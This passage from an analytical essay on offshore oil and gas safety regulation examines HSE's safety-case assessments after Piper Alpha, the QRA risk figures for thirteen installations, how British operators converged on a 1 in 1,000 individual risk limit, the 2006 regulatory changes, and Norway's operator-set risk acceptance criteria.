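The spending figures also support this. Aberdeen University collected costs from 16 oil and gas companies and three drilling companies for 1992 to 1995, including some projected spending. The totals were about £135 million for preparing safety cases and £780 million for remedial work. The largest item the survey named was the temporary refuge, at £202 million, and moving or separating the accommodation cost another £121 million. The refuge was also the only subject on which HSE had published a numerical benchmark. I would not read too much into that, since the deaths in Piper Alpha's accommodation block were reason enough to spend money on refuges, and some of this work would surely have happened without a benchmark.

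HSE rarely used its formal powers. By the end of March 1995 it had served one improvement notice as a result of an assessment. Its procedure gave every company a chance to answer an issue note before any rejection, and a company whose platform would otherwise have to shut down had a strong reason to answer. The absence of refusals is therefore weaker evidence of lenient assessment than it may seem. Wilkinson argued that the public saw only the accepted case and missed the long argument before it. That is fair, but outsiders must then rely on HSE's description of the argument.

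### A questioned limit and a withdrawn rig

HSE gave twelve examples of major changes that followed from its assessments. The changes cost from around £10,000 to around £8 million, and most concerned equipment. For example, one company replaced six mooring lines, and another improved the emergency power supply for its refuge's ventilation. In two examples, HSE and the company disagreed about how much risk was acceptable.

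In one case, HSE asked the operator of a fixed oil and gas platform to justify its upper boundary for ALARP, the limit above which the operator treated risk as intolerable. The operator brought forward its safety upgrades, including fire protection for parts of the structure, by up to a year. HSE did not publish the limit or say whether the operator changed it.

This is direct evidence that HSE challenged at least one self-set criterion. The dispute over the criterion ended in a new construction schedule, plausibly because the platform's risk lay between the company's limit and the stricter one HSE had in mind. The company would then have seen the work as an improvement that could wait, while HSE would have considered the platform's risk already intolerable.

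The other example is the closest the first round came to a refusal. The owner of a semi-submersible drilling rig failed to show that the risks to people on board were tolerable, and would not commit to upgrading it. The owner withdrew the safety case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain. This protected workers in British waters, but the rig may later have exposed a crew elsewhere to the same risk.

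HSE also found "fundamental flaws" in how the owner of a jack-up rig had applied QRA. The owner did substantial new analysis and resubmitted parts of the case.

### Thirteen installations, before and after

HSE's second study looked at whether risk was falling. For 13 installations, the safety case gave enough data to compare a worker's yearly risk of death before and after the planned remedial work. The table gives the risks as deaths per 10,000 workers per year, so the usual upper limit of 1 in 1,000 is 10 on this scale.

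| | Type | Started | On board | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Floating production unit | 1981 | 120 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | Concrete gravity-base platform | 1970 | 183 | 25 | 6.2 |
| 3 | Tension-leg platform | 1981 | 77 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Fixed steel production platform | 1993 | 146 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 5 | Semi-submersible | 1981 | 90 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | Normally unmanned | 1990 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
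| 7 | Normally unmanned | 1990 | 7 | 52 | 52 |
| 8 | Complex | 1968 | 43 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 9 | Fixed steel production platform | 1978 | 155 | 39 | 8.3 |
| 10 | Complex | 1972 | 43 | 6 | 4 |
| 11 | Normally unmanned | 1989 | 11 | 17 | 7.7 |
| 12 | Complex | 1980 | 28 | 11 | 4.8 |
| 13 | Fixed steel production platform | 1978 | 214 | 22 | 5.2 |

Seven of the 13 installations began above the limit and one was exactly at it. After the planned work, only installation 7 would still exceed it. This small unmanned platform had by far the highest risk in the group, at more than five times the limit. The planned work would not reduce that risk, and HSE gave no explanation.

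To turn these figures into expected deaths, HSE multiplied each risk by twice the number on board, since for every worker offshore there is roughly one at home on leave. For installation 9, this gives

$$\text{PLL before} = \frac{39}{10{,}000} \times 2 \times 155 = 1.21$$

$$\text{PLL after} = \frac{8.3}{10{,}000} \times 2 \times 155 = 0.26$$

The operator's own analysis implied more than one death a year on this platform, and the planned upgrades would prevent almost one a year. Completing the upgrades a year earlier on a platform like this would therefore save nearly one life.

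HSE's total for all 13 platforms fell from 4 expected deaths a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70%. Adding up the figures in the table gives 3.96 and 1.12, and the small differences probably come from rounding. HSE attributed 82% of the reduction to three old platforms (2, 9 and 13), all large single structures from the early days of the North Sea. Expected deaths on the other ten fell by only a little over half.

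Risk fell by 55% to 79% at the six installations that started above the limit and improved, and all six ended between 4.4 and 8.3 on the table's scale. The five that started below the limit also improved, by 9% to 48%. Companies therefore kept reducing risk even where they already met the limit, as the ALARP duty was meant to ensure. The larger cuts at installations that started above the limit suggest that the limit also had some effect, though the riskiest platforms were often the oldest, with the most to put right. An exception was Installation 4, which started production in 1993. Its designers probably began work after Piper Alpha, but its calculated risk still started above the limit.

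### Problems with the 70%

HSE had picked these installations because their safety cases contained suitable data, and it did not formally test whether they represented the industry. The installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce and included no jack-up drilling rigs. An operator with a large improvement to report also had more reason than others to calculate it.

A simple check suggests that something is wrong with the absolute numbers. If 8% of the workforce suffered 4 deaths a year and everyone else faced the same risk, there would be about 50 deaths a year across the industry. That would equal a Piper Alpha about every three years, far worse than the British sector's actual record. Either these platforms were much more dangerous than average, the analysts were too pessimistic, or the calculation was wrong.

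The calculation may well have been wrong, because HSE defined individual risk in this study as the risk to a person who is *continuously* exposed. If the figures followed that definition, the multiplier should have been the number on board, not twice that number, and the starting total would be 2 deaths a year instead of 4. Each worker's actual IRPA would also be half the figure in the table, so four installations would be above the limit at the start instead of seven. The difference would be greater for the unmanned platforms, because nobody spends half the year on them. HSE warned that the cases varied in the scope and format of their risk information, so some companies may have counted time on leave and others not.

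This problem does not affect the percentage reduction, because halving both totals leaves it unchanged. HSE used the same reasoning to argue that many uncertainties cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. If an analyst overestimates the frequency of leaks by a factor of three, both figures are three times too high and the fall is still 70%. But errors in the estimated effect of the improvements do not cancel out. If a company's new blast wall fails at half the pressure the analyst assumed, the error affects only the "after" figure.

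Errors also do not cancel when a calculated risk is compared with a fixed limit. If the true risks after the work were twice the calculated ones, installations 2, 9, 11 and 13 would be above the limit again, along with installation 7.

An error of that size would have been unremarkable. Brighton and colleagues found that differences between platforms in the predicted risk from oil and gas leaks might reflect differences in methods, data and assumptions, and not real differences in safety. They gave several examples:

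- Some safety cases considered only leaks from fairly large holes, such as those over 25 mm, without showing that smaller leaks were harmless. Typically about 90% of leaks are small.
- Some analysts had not counted the individual valves, flanges and pumps that could leak. When they did so, the predicted leak rate went up significantly, and even a proper count could be wrong by a factor of two.
- On some analysts' assumptions, an explosion would begin to damage a module at a pressure of 0.3 bar and almost completely wreck it at 0.6 bar. Others claimed to have evidence that there would be no significant damage below 1 bar.

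On the last of these, an explosion of 0.7 bar would destroy the module in one company's safety case and leave it more or less intact in another's. The same limit on individual risk could therefore mean very different standards in practice, as could the same refuge limit when companies defined failure differently.

HSE challenged such calculations. In some cases, its discussions with operators led to new analysis and significant changes in the predicted risk. In others, comparison with the platform's actual leak record raised the predicted frequency. Brighton and colleagues also worried that assumptions about equipment, such as how fast a shutdown system works, were sometimes buried in a QRA reference document, so the people maintaining the system offshore might not know that the safety case depended on that speed.

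The "after" figures describe installations as they would be once the companies had carried out their plans, not necessarily as they were. Baily explained that there had not been time to finish every improvement before the deadline, so HSE had accepted many cases on the basis of a continuing programme of work, which sometimes included further analysis. By August 1996 oil companies were under pressure to cut costs and were "critically reviewing" some measures that had once seemed worthwhile, because there might now be better ways of achieving the same thing. HSE's inspectors were checking what companies had delivered and assessing the technical arguments for the alternatives.

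Some of those alternatives may have been just as good, but HSE had less leverage once it had accepted a case. A company that promised a fire wall in 1995 and proposed something cheaper in 1996 already had its accepted case, and HSE had to argue the point again. Baily also noted that offshore practice could easily deviate from the accepted case. Inspectors had already used their enforcement powers against one company that had not kept a commitment to pass on essential hazard information.

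The Regulations were not the only cause of the improvement. HSE acknowledged that the three old platforms were undergoing substantial modification partly for commercial reasons, and that companies had been acting on the lessons of Piper Alpha since 1988. Smaller crews do not explain the fall, because HSE used the same number on board before and after. HSE called the 70% fall in individual risk broadly compatible with the prediction in an earlier cost-benefit analysis that better hardware would cut the risk of a major disaster by 90% within three years. That comparison is generous, because a 70% cut leaves three times as much risk as a 90% cut, and individual risk also includes everyday accidents.

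### What managers and workers thought

In early 1995, Aberdeen University researchers interviewed 78 managers from 16 oil and gas companies, five drilling companies and four contractors. Nearly all supported the idea of a safety case. Only one duty holder, a drilling company, was plainly negative. It thought the rules dealt with the dangers of fixed production platforms and made little sense for drilling rigs. Three smaller companies had been too busy to take part, so the survey may have missed some of the most heavily burdened companies.

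Managers found QRA useful for ranking risks, finding ones they had not known about, and deciding where maintenance money would do the most good. They were much less sure about the totals. Some doubted that an installation's overall PLL figure meant much, and others found it hard to accept a result that contradicted their technical knowledge and experience. This distinction is sensible because overestimating every risk threefold would not change the ranking, but it would change the total, which an acceptance criterion depends on.

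Most duty holders had also contracted out the QRA, even though they were supposed to understand and take responsibility for their risks. They usually did so because they lacked the expertise or the people, and the QRA was often the only part of the safety case they did not prepare themselves. Many were already bringing the work back in-house, because their own specialists understood the installation better and would still be there to answer questions after the report was finished. The researchers expected more in-house work when companies resubmitted their cases, which they had to do every three years at the time.

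Managers generally thought that changes in management and attitudes had done more for safety than the new equipment. If they were right, the 13-installation study missed much of the benefit, because it counted only what analysts could put into a risk calculation. But interviews with managers are weak evidence for this, and the researchers said a proper evaluation would have to examine documents and practice offshore.

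The researchers also collected 1,102 questionnaires from workers on their way offshore. Of these workers, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks, and only eight people said it made them less confident. Yet nearly a quarter believed that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote it. Some of that confidence evidently rested on a belief that the regulator had decided what was safe, which the system was designed to avoid.

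### Later verdicts on the first round

After the system had been running for several years, HSE commissioned another evaluation, *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999), by Aberdeen University's consultants, AUPEC. According to TÜV Rheinland's *Deepwater aftermath*, most of the people consulted felt that the new legal framework helped companies to manage risk effectively, but doubts remained about its complexity. Wilkinson also described the overall conclusion as positive. This confirms that the system was still popular with the people who operated it at the end of the decade, but their approval does not measure risk.

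People who had worked with the early safety cases were more critical of the use of numbers. In *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, Whewell, a former director of HSE's offshore division, recalled complex arguments between QRA experts in the industry and in HSE over studies written by consultants who had little to do with running the installations. Two experts with the same basic data could reach different conclusions, so a company could manipulate the result if it wished. Companies increasingly used QRA to argue that they needed no further safety measures, the opposite of what the law intended. In his view, once a safety case contained a single "acceptable risk" figure for the whole installation, the duty holder became less willing to accept improvements.

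This seems to conflict with the 13 installations, where companies below the limit kept reducing their risk. Both may be true, because HSE could include only safety cases that gave the risk before and after remedial work. Its study may therefore have missed companies that used QRA to argue that no remedial work was needed.

Wilkinson gave an example of the kind of argument Whewell meant. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran through a corridor next to the accommodation block. According to the company's QRA, the risk did not justify any modifications. Experienced engineers disagreed. Moving the riser or building a separate accommodation platform was not reasonably practicable, but the company did strengthen the blast walls and the pipeline supports and fit a system to release the gas pressure automatically in an emergency.

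## How company criteria converged, 1995 to 2006

By 1998 offshore companies commonly used the same upper limit for a worker's yearly risk of death, 1 in 1,000. In its assessment principles of that year, HSE told duty holders to set their own criteria for individual risk and described this upper limit as "common practice", along with a lower limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The passage is in HSE's *Marine risk assessment* (2002), a guide that the consultancy Det Norske Veritas (DNV) wrote for the regulator. Eight years earlier Cox had found agreement on the three-band framework but not on its numbers, so the upper figure must have become standard during the first round of safety cases or soon after.

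HSE's position had changed little by 2006. In its revised principles, HSE wrote that 1 in 1,000 "has typically been used within the offshore industry" as the maximum tolerable risk. Offshore Information Sheet 3/2006 likewise described 1 in 1,000 as the typical choice, and left duty holders to set their own tolerability criteria. The sheet was still on HSE's *Offshore topics* page in July 2026.

This evidence is second-hand, and HSE, DNV and Lewis described what companies usually did without saying which company used which limit. Spouge's guide drew partly on documents that were "confidential but widely circulated within the offshore industry", so people inside the industry could probably compare their standards. Outsiders have to rely on the regulator and the consultants for the general pattern.

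### A nuclear limit with offshore workers in it

The 1 in 1,000 figure came from the nuclear industry. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992 after the inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point.

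In the revised version, HSE considered the very few nuclear workers who received close to 15 millisieverts of radiation a year, the dose that the National Radiological Protection Board advised against exceeding regularly. HSE put the average yearly risk of death from one millisievert a year at about 1 in 20,000. For these workers, that implies a risk of

$$15 \times \frac{1}{20{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}300}$$

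HSE compared this with the riskier jobs in other risky industries, such as coalface mining, roofing and offshore oil work. The statistics had gaps, but 1 in 1,000 was broadly the highest risk that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, including divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers, faced more. HSE therefore drew the line between "just about tolerable" and unacceptable at 1 in 1,000.

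HSE based the limit on the risk workers already tolerated, not on what a well-run company could achieve. Using it offshore is also somewhat circular, because the risk to offshore workers was part of the evidence for it. An industry will rarely exceed a limit that matches the risk in its own more dangerous jobs.

In 1992, HSE noted that regulators were increasingly applying its approach to other major industrial risks, but warned that this did not mean applying precisely the same limits, since people find some risks easier to accept than others.

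Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, had suggested instead that the average risk to workers at a plant should be no more than 1 in 5,000. HSE thought this was useful to managers but unsuitable as a standard, because the average depends on which workers the company counts. If 100 maintenance workers each face a risk of 1 in 1,000, including 400 office staff with almost no risk in the calculation lowers the average to 1 in 5,000 without making anyone safer.

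In 1993 S. Schofield, whom Spouge's guide lists among the staff of HSE's offshore division, proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to the average individual risk on an installation. A platform could then pass even if the risk to its drillers or maintenance crew was above the limit. HSE's 1998 principles partly addressed this by calling for companies to take account of people exposed to exceptional risks. HSE's general framework allowed "fairly exceptional" groups to exceed 1 in 1,000, but DNV concluded that no offshore workers qualified, not even divers, whom HSE had named as an exception in 1992.

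### A limit most platforms could meet

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, kept the 1 in 1,000 limit but conceded that such limits "rarely bite", because HSE had derived them for the activities hardest to control and most British industries did much better. In 1999/2000 the fatality rate in mining and quarrying, which included offshore oil and gas, was 1 in 14,564, about a fifteenth of the limit. A single year is poor evidence about rare disasters, so this comparison probably makes the industry look safer than it was.

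DNV reported that the average individual risk across installations in the British sector was about 6 in 10,000 a year from 1977 to 1991, a period that includes Piper Alpha. The average worker's risk was therefore within the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year even with the industry's deadliest accident counted. By 1991 DNV's estimate of the average had dropped to 4 in 10,000. Most installations were well below 1 in 1,000, but some came close to it or exceeded it.

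A risk can be below the limit and still be high by everyday standards. A worker who spent 30 years offshore at a risk of exactly 1 in 1,000 a year would have about a 3% chance of dying at work. Lewis calculated that a person would have to make 116 hang-gliding flights or 320 rock climbs in a year to run the same annual risk. If all 200 workers on the invented platform were at the limit, one would die every five years on average.

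### Stricter targets for new designs

Companies often set stricter targets for new platforms. Lewis reported that these design targets were commonly between 1 and 3 in 10,000, up to ten times stricter than the general limit. Schofield's 1993 proposal had included a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 for new and modern installations, although DNV pointed out that neither this nor his upper limit was an official HSE criterion for offshore use. HSE had taken a similar approach for people living near nuclear plants, keeping a general limit of 1 in 10,000 for members of the public and adopting a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new stations.

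The choice between a target of 1 in 10,000 and one of 3 in 10,000 can decide whether a design passes. On the invented platform, the average worker's total risk is 1.5 in 10,000, which meets the looser target but not the stricter one. Helicopter flights, falls and dropped loads already contribute 1 in 10,000, so the owner could meet the stricter target only by eliminating the gas fire. DNV gave a similar hypothetical example, in which maintenance workers' risk exceeded even the general limit, mainly because of transport, and no improvement in the installation's marine safety could have brought it within the limit.

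A platform that missed its design target would still be well inside the tolerable band, so the company's managers could decide how strictly to apply the target. Designers could also use the calculations without any target. Crawley, Grant and Green (1995), in *A Methodology for Concept Risk Assessment of Offshore Developments*, described a method that their consultancy, WS Atkins, had developed for ranking early design options. It used individual risk for each type of job, temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF), and potential loss of life (PLL) from construction to abandonment. Ranking let designers identify the safest option rather than just those that met the company's target.

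### No common limit on disasters

Individual risk does not distinguish between accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many. If 200 workers each have a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, deaths on the platform will average one every 50 years. That average could come from a single death every 50 years or from one accident every 5,000 years that kills 100 people. Safety cases exist mainly because of accidents that kill many people, and the companies did not agree on criteria for these.

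A company that wanted to limit such accidents usually drew a line on an FN diagram, a graph of how often accidents kill *N* or more people. If the platform's calculated curve rose above the line, the risk was intolerable. Lewis found that regulators' lines around the world differed by a factor of more than 100, and that those used by a small sample of international operators varied about as widely. Some operators, including American corporations, had their own lines, and many others, including European ones, had none. Lewis knew of no organisation that set an explicit limit on PLL.

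He also showed how a company might draw its line, and his example helps to explain the variation. The company asks how often it could have a disaster and still survive the reaction of shareholders, regulators, the media and the public. Suppose it decides that its survival would be in serious doubt if accidents killing ten or more people happened more than once in 10 years, or accidents killing 100 or more happened more than once in 300 years, across all its facilities. If it has 30 facilities and divides the risk equally, the limits for each one are

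$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{30} = \frac{1}{300} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{300} \times \frac{1}{30} = \frac{1}{9{,}000}$$

A company with the same concerns but only three facilities would get criteria of 1 in 30 and 1 in 900. Its workers would have a tenth of the protection, for a reason unrelated to their platform. This is a sensible way to manage a company's exposure, but it is strange to use it to decide how much danger a crew should face.

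HSE published one figure for multiple deaths. In 2001 it proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should count as intolerable if it was likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure came from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE gave the example of a chemical works next to a housing estate and warned that the criterion might not be valid for very different types of risk.

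Applied offshore, the Canvey Island limit would have conflicted with HSE's own refuge benchmark. If the refuge on a platform with 100 people fails once in 1,000 years, and each failure kills at least half of them, the platform meets the benchmark but has five times the risk that the Canvey Island limit allows.

Fixed limits on group risk also raised practical objections. DNV noted that such a limit would be strictest for the largest installations. A company might respond by dividing one development into several small platforms, which could increase the total risk. In principle the limit should depend on how much benefit the installation brings, but nobody had found a suitable way of calculating that. Schofield suggested making the limit proportional to the number of people on board. For a limit on expected deaths, this is equivalent to an individual limit, because dividing by the number on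 board gives the same figure for every platform. Most studies used no group limit and relied on individual risk and cost-benefit analysis.

### Why companies chose the same number

The simplest explanation for the convergence on 1 in 1,000 is that companies took the number from HSE. Comparing the different criteria supports this.

| Criterion | What companies used | What HSE had published |
|---|---|---|
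| Upper limit on a worker's yearly risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Target for new designs | 1 to 3 in 10,000 | No official offshore figure; Schofield proposed 1 in 10,000 |
| Spending to save one life | About £6 million | £1 million, times a multiple with no agreed standard |
| Accidents that kill many people | Widely varying limits, or none | A figure meant mainly for the public near industrial sites |

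Companies agreed most closely where HSE had published a figure for workers, and least where it had not. If shared consultants had been the main cause, limits on multiple deaths should have converged as well as limits on individual risk, since companies could hire the same consultants for both. This is an imperfect test, because Lewis's sample of operators was small and international, and a limit on disasters is harder to define than a limit on one person's risk.

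Consultants probably helped the number to spread. Spouge wrote that the pool of expertise in risk assessment was very small and that few people had experience of more than one or two applications. Wendes (1992), in *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment*, reported that BP had to assess 28 installations at once, in a short time, when experts were scarce across the industry. BP began with a pilot study, then used a central team, and later handed the work to groups for the individual installations.

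Spouge's guide also shows close connections between its writers and supervisors. Amoco, Chevron, Exxon and Mobil sponsored it with four regulators, including HSE. It lists the name D. J. Bridge twice, for HSE on the steering group and for DNV Technica among the contractors.

The £6 million figure is the best candidate for a number that spread in this way. HSE left each duty holder to decide how far to go beyond its £1 million value of a life, but the industry typically used six times that value. Companies chose a high multiple because society is particularly concerned about accidents that kill many people at once. The multiple therefore partly made up for the lack of a limit on the risk of such accidents. In 2006 HSE adopted the industry's figure as the minimum it would expect.

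HSE's assessors gave companies another reason to choose 1 in 1,000. Their own guide, the assessment principles, described this limit as common practice. A looser limit would have invited a demand for justification, like the one an operator received in the first round. A stricter one might have forced a company to declare some of its older platforms intolerable, and would have gained it little with HSE. The 1 in 1,000 limit was also lenient enough that most installations could meet it without spending anything, which made it easy to choose. This explanation is an inference from companies' incentives, all of which favoured this limit.

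### What agreement on a lenient limit proves

Companies' agreement on a limit of 1 in 1,000 is weak evidence that they shared a view of how safe a platform should be, because two companies could both adopt it while one designed for a risk of 1 in 10,000 and the other accepted 9 in 10,000. The agreement does show that companies rarely used their freedom to propose a looser limit than HSE's.

Defenders of the system would reply that the ALARP duty, not the limit, was meant to drive improvement. DNV made this argument in 2002, writing that the criterion might appear "rather lenient for many installations" but that few risks would come near it if companies also applied ALARP. HSE's principles called for a more rigorous demonstration as the risk approached the limit. HSE's early study of 13 installations fits this argument, since risk fell even at those that started below the limit.

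The £6 million multiple often mattered more than the limit. Smoke dampers on the invented platform cost £4 million per life saved, so the owner had to fit them under the multiple but could have refused if the threshold had been £1 million.

Company practice on this also varied somewhat. Lewis gave an example of banded guidelines that called for considering measures costing between $1 million and $10 million per life saved, and counted them as effective if individual risk was high. The dampers would have fallen into that band at 2007 exchange rates. A company relying only on such a table could have decided that its workers' risk was too low to justify the dampers, although they cost less than HSE's minimum.

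The defence therefore depends on how well companies and HSE handled the ALARP argument, and the record on that is less reassuring. According to DNV's summary, the 1999 evaluation of the offshore regime found too little agreement, both within the industry and within HSE, on how to use QRA results. DNV itself acknowledged that the standard limits nearly always led to the answer "tolerable if ALARP" and so added little to decision-making. Companies agreed much less about the calculations that did affect decisions than they did about these limits.

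DNV also warned that analysts could be tempted to bias their results to meet well-known criteria, especially where the regulator set the criteria and the operator did the analysis. Letting companies set their own criteria was supposed to avoid this, because a company has less reason to bias an analysis to meet its own criteria than to meet someone else's. But once companies had adopted HSE's number, they were largely back in the situation DNV had warned about.

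### What changed in 2006

The 2005 Safety Case Regulations came into force on 6 April 2006 and removed the specific requirement for QRA, which the 1992 Regulations had imposed for the refuge and the means of evacuation. HSE still thought QRA appropriate for some risks, such as those that depend on repair options or the interval between inspections. For others, a company could use a simpler scoring method or a purely qualitative argument, as long as it explained its choice.

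HSE had been moving in this direction for some time. Its 1998 guidance favoured qualitative arguments where good practice was clear and called for numerical support where it was less clear. The 1999 evaluation recorded complaints that QRA was too mathematical and noted a move back to more traditional methods. DNV suspected that the compulsory calculation for refuges had led people in the maritime industry to equate risk assessment with QRA.

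The Regulations also reworded the ALARP demonstration. Previously a company had to show that it had reduced, or would reduce, major accident risks to the lowest reasonably practicable level. Now it had to show that it would control them in compliance with the "relevant statutory provisions", meaning the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and its associated regulations. Reducing risk so far as is reasonably practicable is a central duty under that Act, so companies still had to meet the old test. HSE stated that the changes did not lower the standard of demonstration.

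This is convincing as a matter of law. The effect on numerical criteria is less clear, because a limit is of no use without a calculated risk to compare with it. After 2006 a company could in principle make its case for a refuge without calculating a TRIF, provided HSE accepted its reasons. But it would find it harder to use a favourable calculation to conceal a weak refuge. HSE's new principles called for particular attention to any use of QRA to justify *not* fitting a safety measure, which was the misuse Whewell had complained of. If engineering judgement or good practice favoured fitting the measure, the company had to explain its reasoning in detail.

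For new platforms, a design notification replaced the design safety case, and companies had to submit it earlier. HSE would comment on anything that might later make the operational safety case unacceptable, but it would not formally assess or accept the notification. Companies applied their strictest targets at this design stage. HSE could therefore question a weak target while the design was still relatively easy to change, but it could not withhold acceptance until the company submitted the operational safety case, when changes would cost far more.

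Companies also had to consult workers' safety representatives when they prepared, reviewed or revised a safety case, and to show in the case how they had done so. In 1992 HSE had written that final judgements about whether a risk is tolerable belong to the people who bear it, not to experts alone. The representatives could now comment on a company's risk limits along with the rest of its case, but the company still set those limits.

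## Norway and Newfoundland: operators required by law to write criteria, 1990 to 2026

British operators could propose their own risk limits, but Norwegian operators were required to. In 1990 the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate issued regulations on risk analysis, in force from 1991, that required every operator to set safety objectives and risk acceptance criteria and to use analysis to make sure it met them. Because the regulations left the numbers to the operators, Norway shows what companies do when they must set limits but can choose the values.

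*Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), an evaluation by the consultancy Proactima for the regulator, describes how Norway came to require operators to write their own criteria. Before 1980 several authorities had each written detailed offshore rules, some of which contradicted one another, and constant inspection gave some people the impression that the state had taken over responsibility for safety. In 1980 the *Alexander Kielland*, a floating platform converted into living quarters, lost one of its five legs and capsized, killing 123 people. A reform in 1985 put responsibility firmly on the licence holders, above all the operator. Under this principle of "internal control", a company must have a documented system to ensure that it meets every requirement. It seemed to follow that the company should also decide how much risk it would tolerate.

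### What operators must set, and what the state kept

The directorate's safety functions passed in 2004 to a separate Petroleum Safety Authority, now called Havtil. The current duty is in Havtil's *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, in wording last changed on 1 January 2018. The operator, or the company responsible for a mobile rig, must set criteria for:

- everyone on the installation as a whole, and groups of workers exposed to particular risk;
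- loss of the main safety functions, such as escape routes and shelter;
- acute pollution;
- damage to third parties.

The company must then use these criteria to assess the results of its risk analyses. The section contains no figures, and Havtil's guidelines still cover it.

The state still sets some limits itself. The most important, which dates from the 1981 guidelines, is 1 in 10,000 a year for loss of a main safety function. The authorities also set criteria for the loads that structures and marine systems must withstand. Other state requirements do not involve probability. Every installation under the petroleum rules must have free-fall lifeboats with spare capacity and a fire-water system of a prescribed standard, and its designers must plan for the worst credible process fire, assuming that the shutdown system works. A company cannot use a risk analysis to avoid these minimum requirements.

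Norwegian operators also have a duty much like Britain's ALARP duty, to keep reducing risk beyond the minimum level. But according to *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko?* (Vinnem, 2021), this duty has received much less attention than the acceptance criteria. ALARP has firmer support from the courts in Britain, where companies must also document far more fully which safety measures they considered, which they rejected and when they will carry out the rest. Norway therefore relied more heavily on the acceptance criteria, so any weakness in them would be more serious.

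### The same limit for more than twenty years

Vinnem, a retired professor who runs the consultancy Preventor, wrote his report on his own initiative to supplement Proactima's. He found that almost every Norwegian operator had chosen the same limit for the average risk to people on its production installations, a fatal accident rate (FAR) of 10. This means 10 deaths per 100 million hours spent on board, including time off. For the most exposed group of workers, most operators chose a limit of 20 and one chose 25.

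A FAR can be turned into a yearly risk for comparison with Britain. A worker who spends half the year on board, as on the invented platform, is there for about 4,380 hours, so a FAR of 10 gives

$$\text{IRPA} = \frac{10}{100{,}000{,}000} \times 4{,}380 \approx \frac{4.4}{10{,}000}$$

On the same assumption, the limits of 20 and 25 for the most exposed workers come to about 0.9 and 1.1 in 1,000. Norwegian companies thus ended up with nearly the same upper limit for an individual worker as British ones. (A worker with longer leave would face a lower yearly risk at the same FAR.)

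This agreement complicates the explanation that British companies converged by copying HSE's number. Companies in Norway also converged, although the prevailing view there was that the authorities could not define tolerable risk for personnel because that was the companies' responsibility. Abrahamsen and colleagues report that operators typically based the level on earlier practice, so imitation seems to have been enough to produce convergence without a number from the regulator.

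The limit then did not change for more than 20 years, while offshore work became much safer. Thirteen people died on Norwegian production installations between 1981 and 2000. Over the next 20 years there were two fatal accidents, the last in 2009. These few accidents are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, but Vinnem and a colleague used statistics up to 2017 to predict a FAR that included major accidents. Their prediction was only slightly over 1 for production installations and slightly over 2 for mobile drilling rigs.

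In 2020 people spent about 55.5 million hours on board Norwegian production installations. At the companies' limit, the expected number of deaths would be

$$55.5 \text{ million} \times \frac{10}{100 \text{ million}} \approx 5.6 \text{ per year}$$

Vinnem gives the figure as about one death every other year, but a FAR of 1 would produce that rate. The gap is therefore even wider than he suggests, because the industry could have had five or six deaths every year and still been roughly at its own limit.

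The limit stopped constraining anyone because the industry's performance improved beyond it. This differs from the three kinds of drift described earlier, since no company loosened its limit and the problem does not depend on altered calculations or rusting equipment. Someone comparing old and new editions of a company's criteria would find the same number in both and might conclude that the limit still had the same effect.

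Vinnem wrote that nobody had attended to the growing mismatch. He said the regulator had worked seriously on other parts of risk management, including safety barriers, but had not made the criteria a priority. In 2013 a government-appointed expert group that included him had called the handling of major accident risk a possible Achilles heel of the Norwegian system. The group noted that neither the rules nor the regulator's practice provided for explicit approval of risk analyses, and it recommended giving much more weight to how companies applied their criteria. According to Vinnem, the regulator took no concrete step to change the rules or its practice on this point until Proactima's report of December 2020. By contrast, HSE had asked one British operator to justify its upper limit during the first round of safety cases.

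### Pollution and unmanned platforms

Tightening a limit might be easiest to justify for pollution. Vinnem thought society had good reason to want stricter limits in the Barents Sea than elsewhere, because a large spill in the far north could be catastrophic. The industry also had a reason, since such a spill might lead politicians to shut down much of its business. Yet the companies had not raised the question. The regulator's yearly risk figures did not show that environmental risk was lower in the north than in the North Sea, or that it had fallen as clearly over time as risk to personnel.

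Norwegian companies have begun to build simple, unmanned wellhead platforms with very few safety systems. Crews visit them by ship a few times a year. Vinnem found that companies seemed to accept a higher risk during these visits because they were short. The crews may see it differently, since visiting such platforms could be their main job. A technician who spends the whole season going from one to the next faces the higher risk nearly constantly. Vinnem argued that people should be equally well protected while on board, however long they stay.

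### Which limits affected designs

Norwegian researchers had questioned the criteria long before these reports. Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues (2004), in *Use of risk acceptance criteria in Norwegian offshore industry*, reviewed the reasons for using them and examined how judging a risk acceptable relates to the costs and benefits of reducing it. A risk can easily meet the criteria even when reducing it further is worthwhile. On the invented platform, the average worker's total risk of 1.5 in 10,000 corresponds to a FAR of about 3.4, well within the usual Norwegian limit, but the smoke dampers would still be worth fitting.

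*On the use of risk acceptance criteria* (Aven and Vinnem, 2005) described a system with no pre-set limits. Aven and Vinnem believed that companies could do better by looking for improvements that were cost-effective in a wide sense, similar to the British ALARP principle. An analyst can compare two locations for the living quarters and find the safer one without knowing how much total risk the company is prepared to accept, although most people in the industry had assumed that a risk analysis was meaningless without a limit to compare it with.

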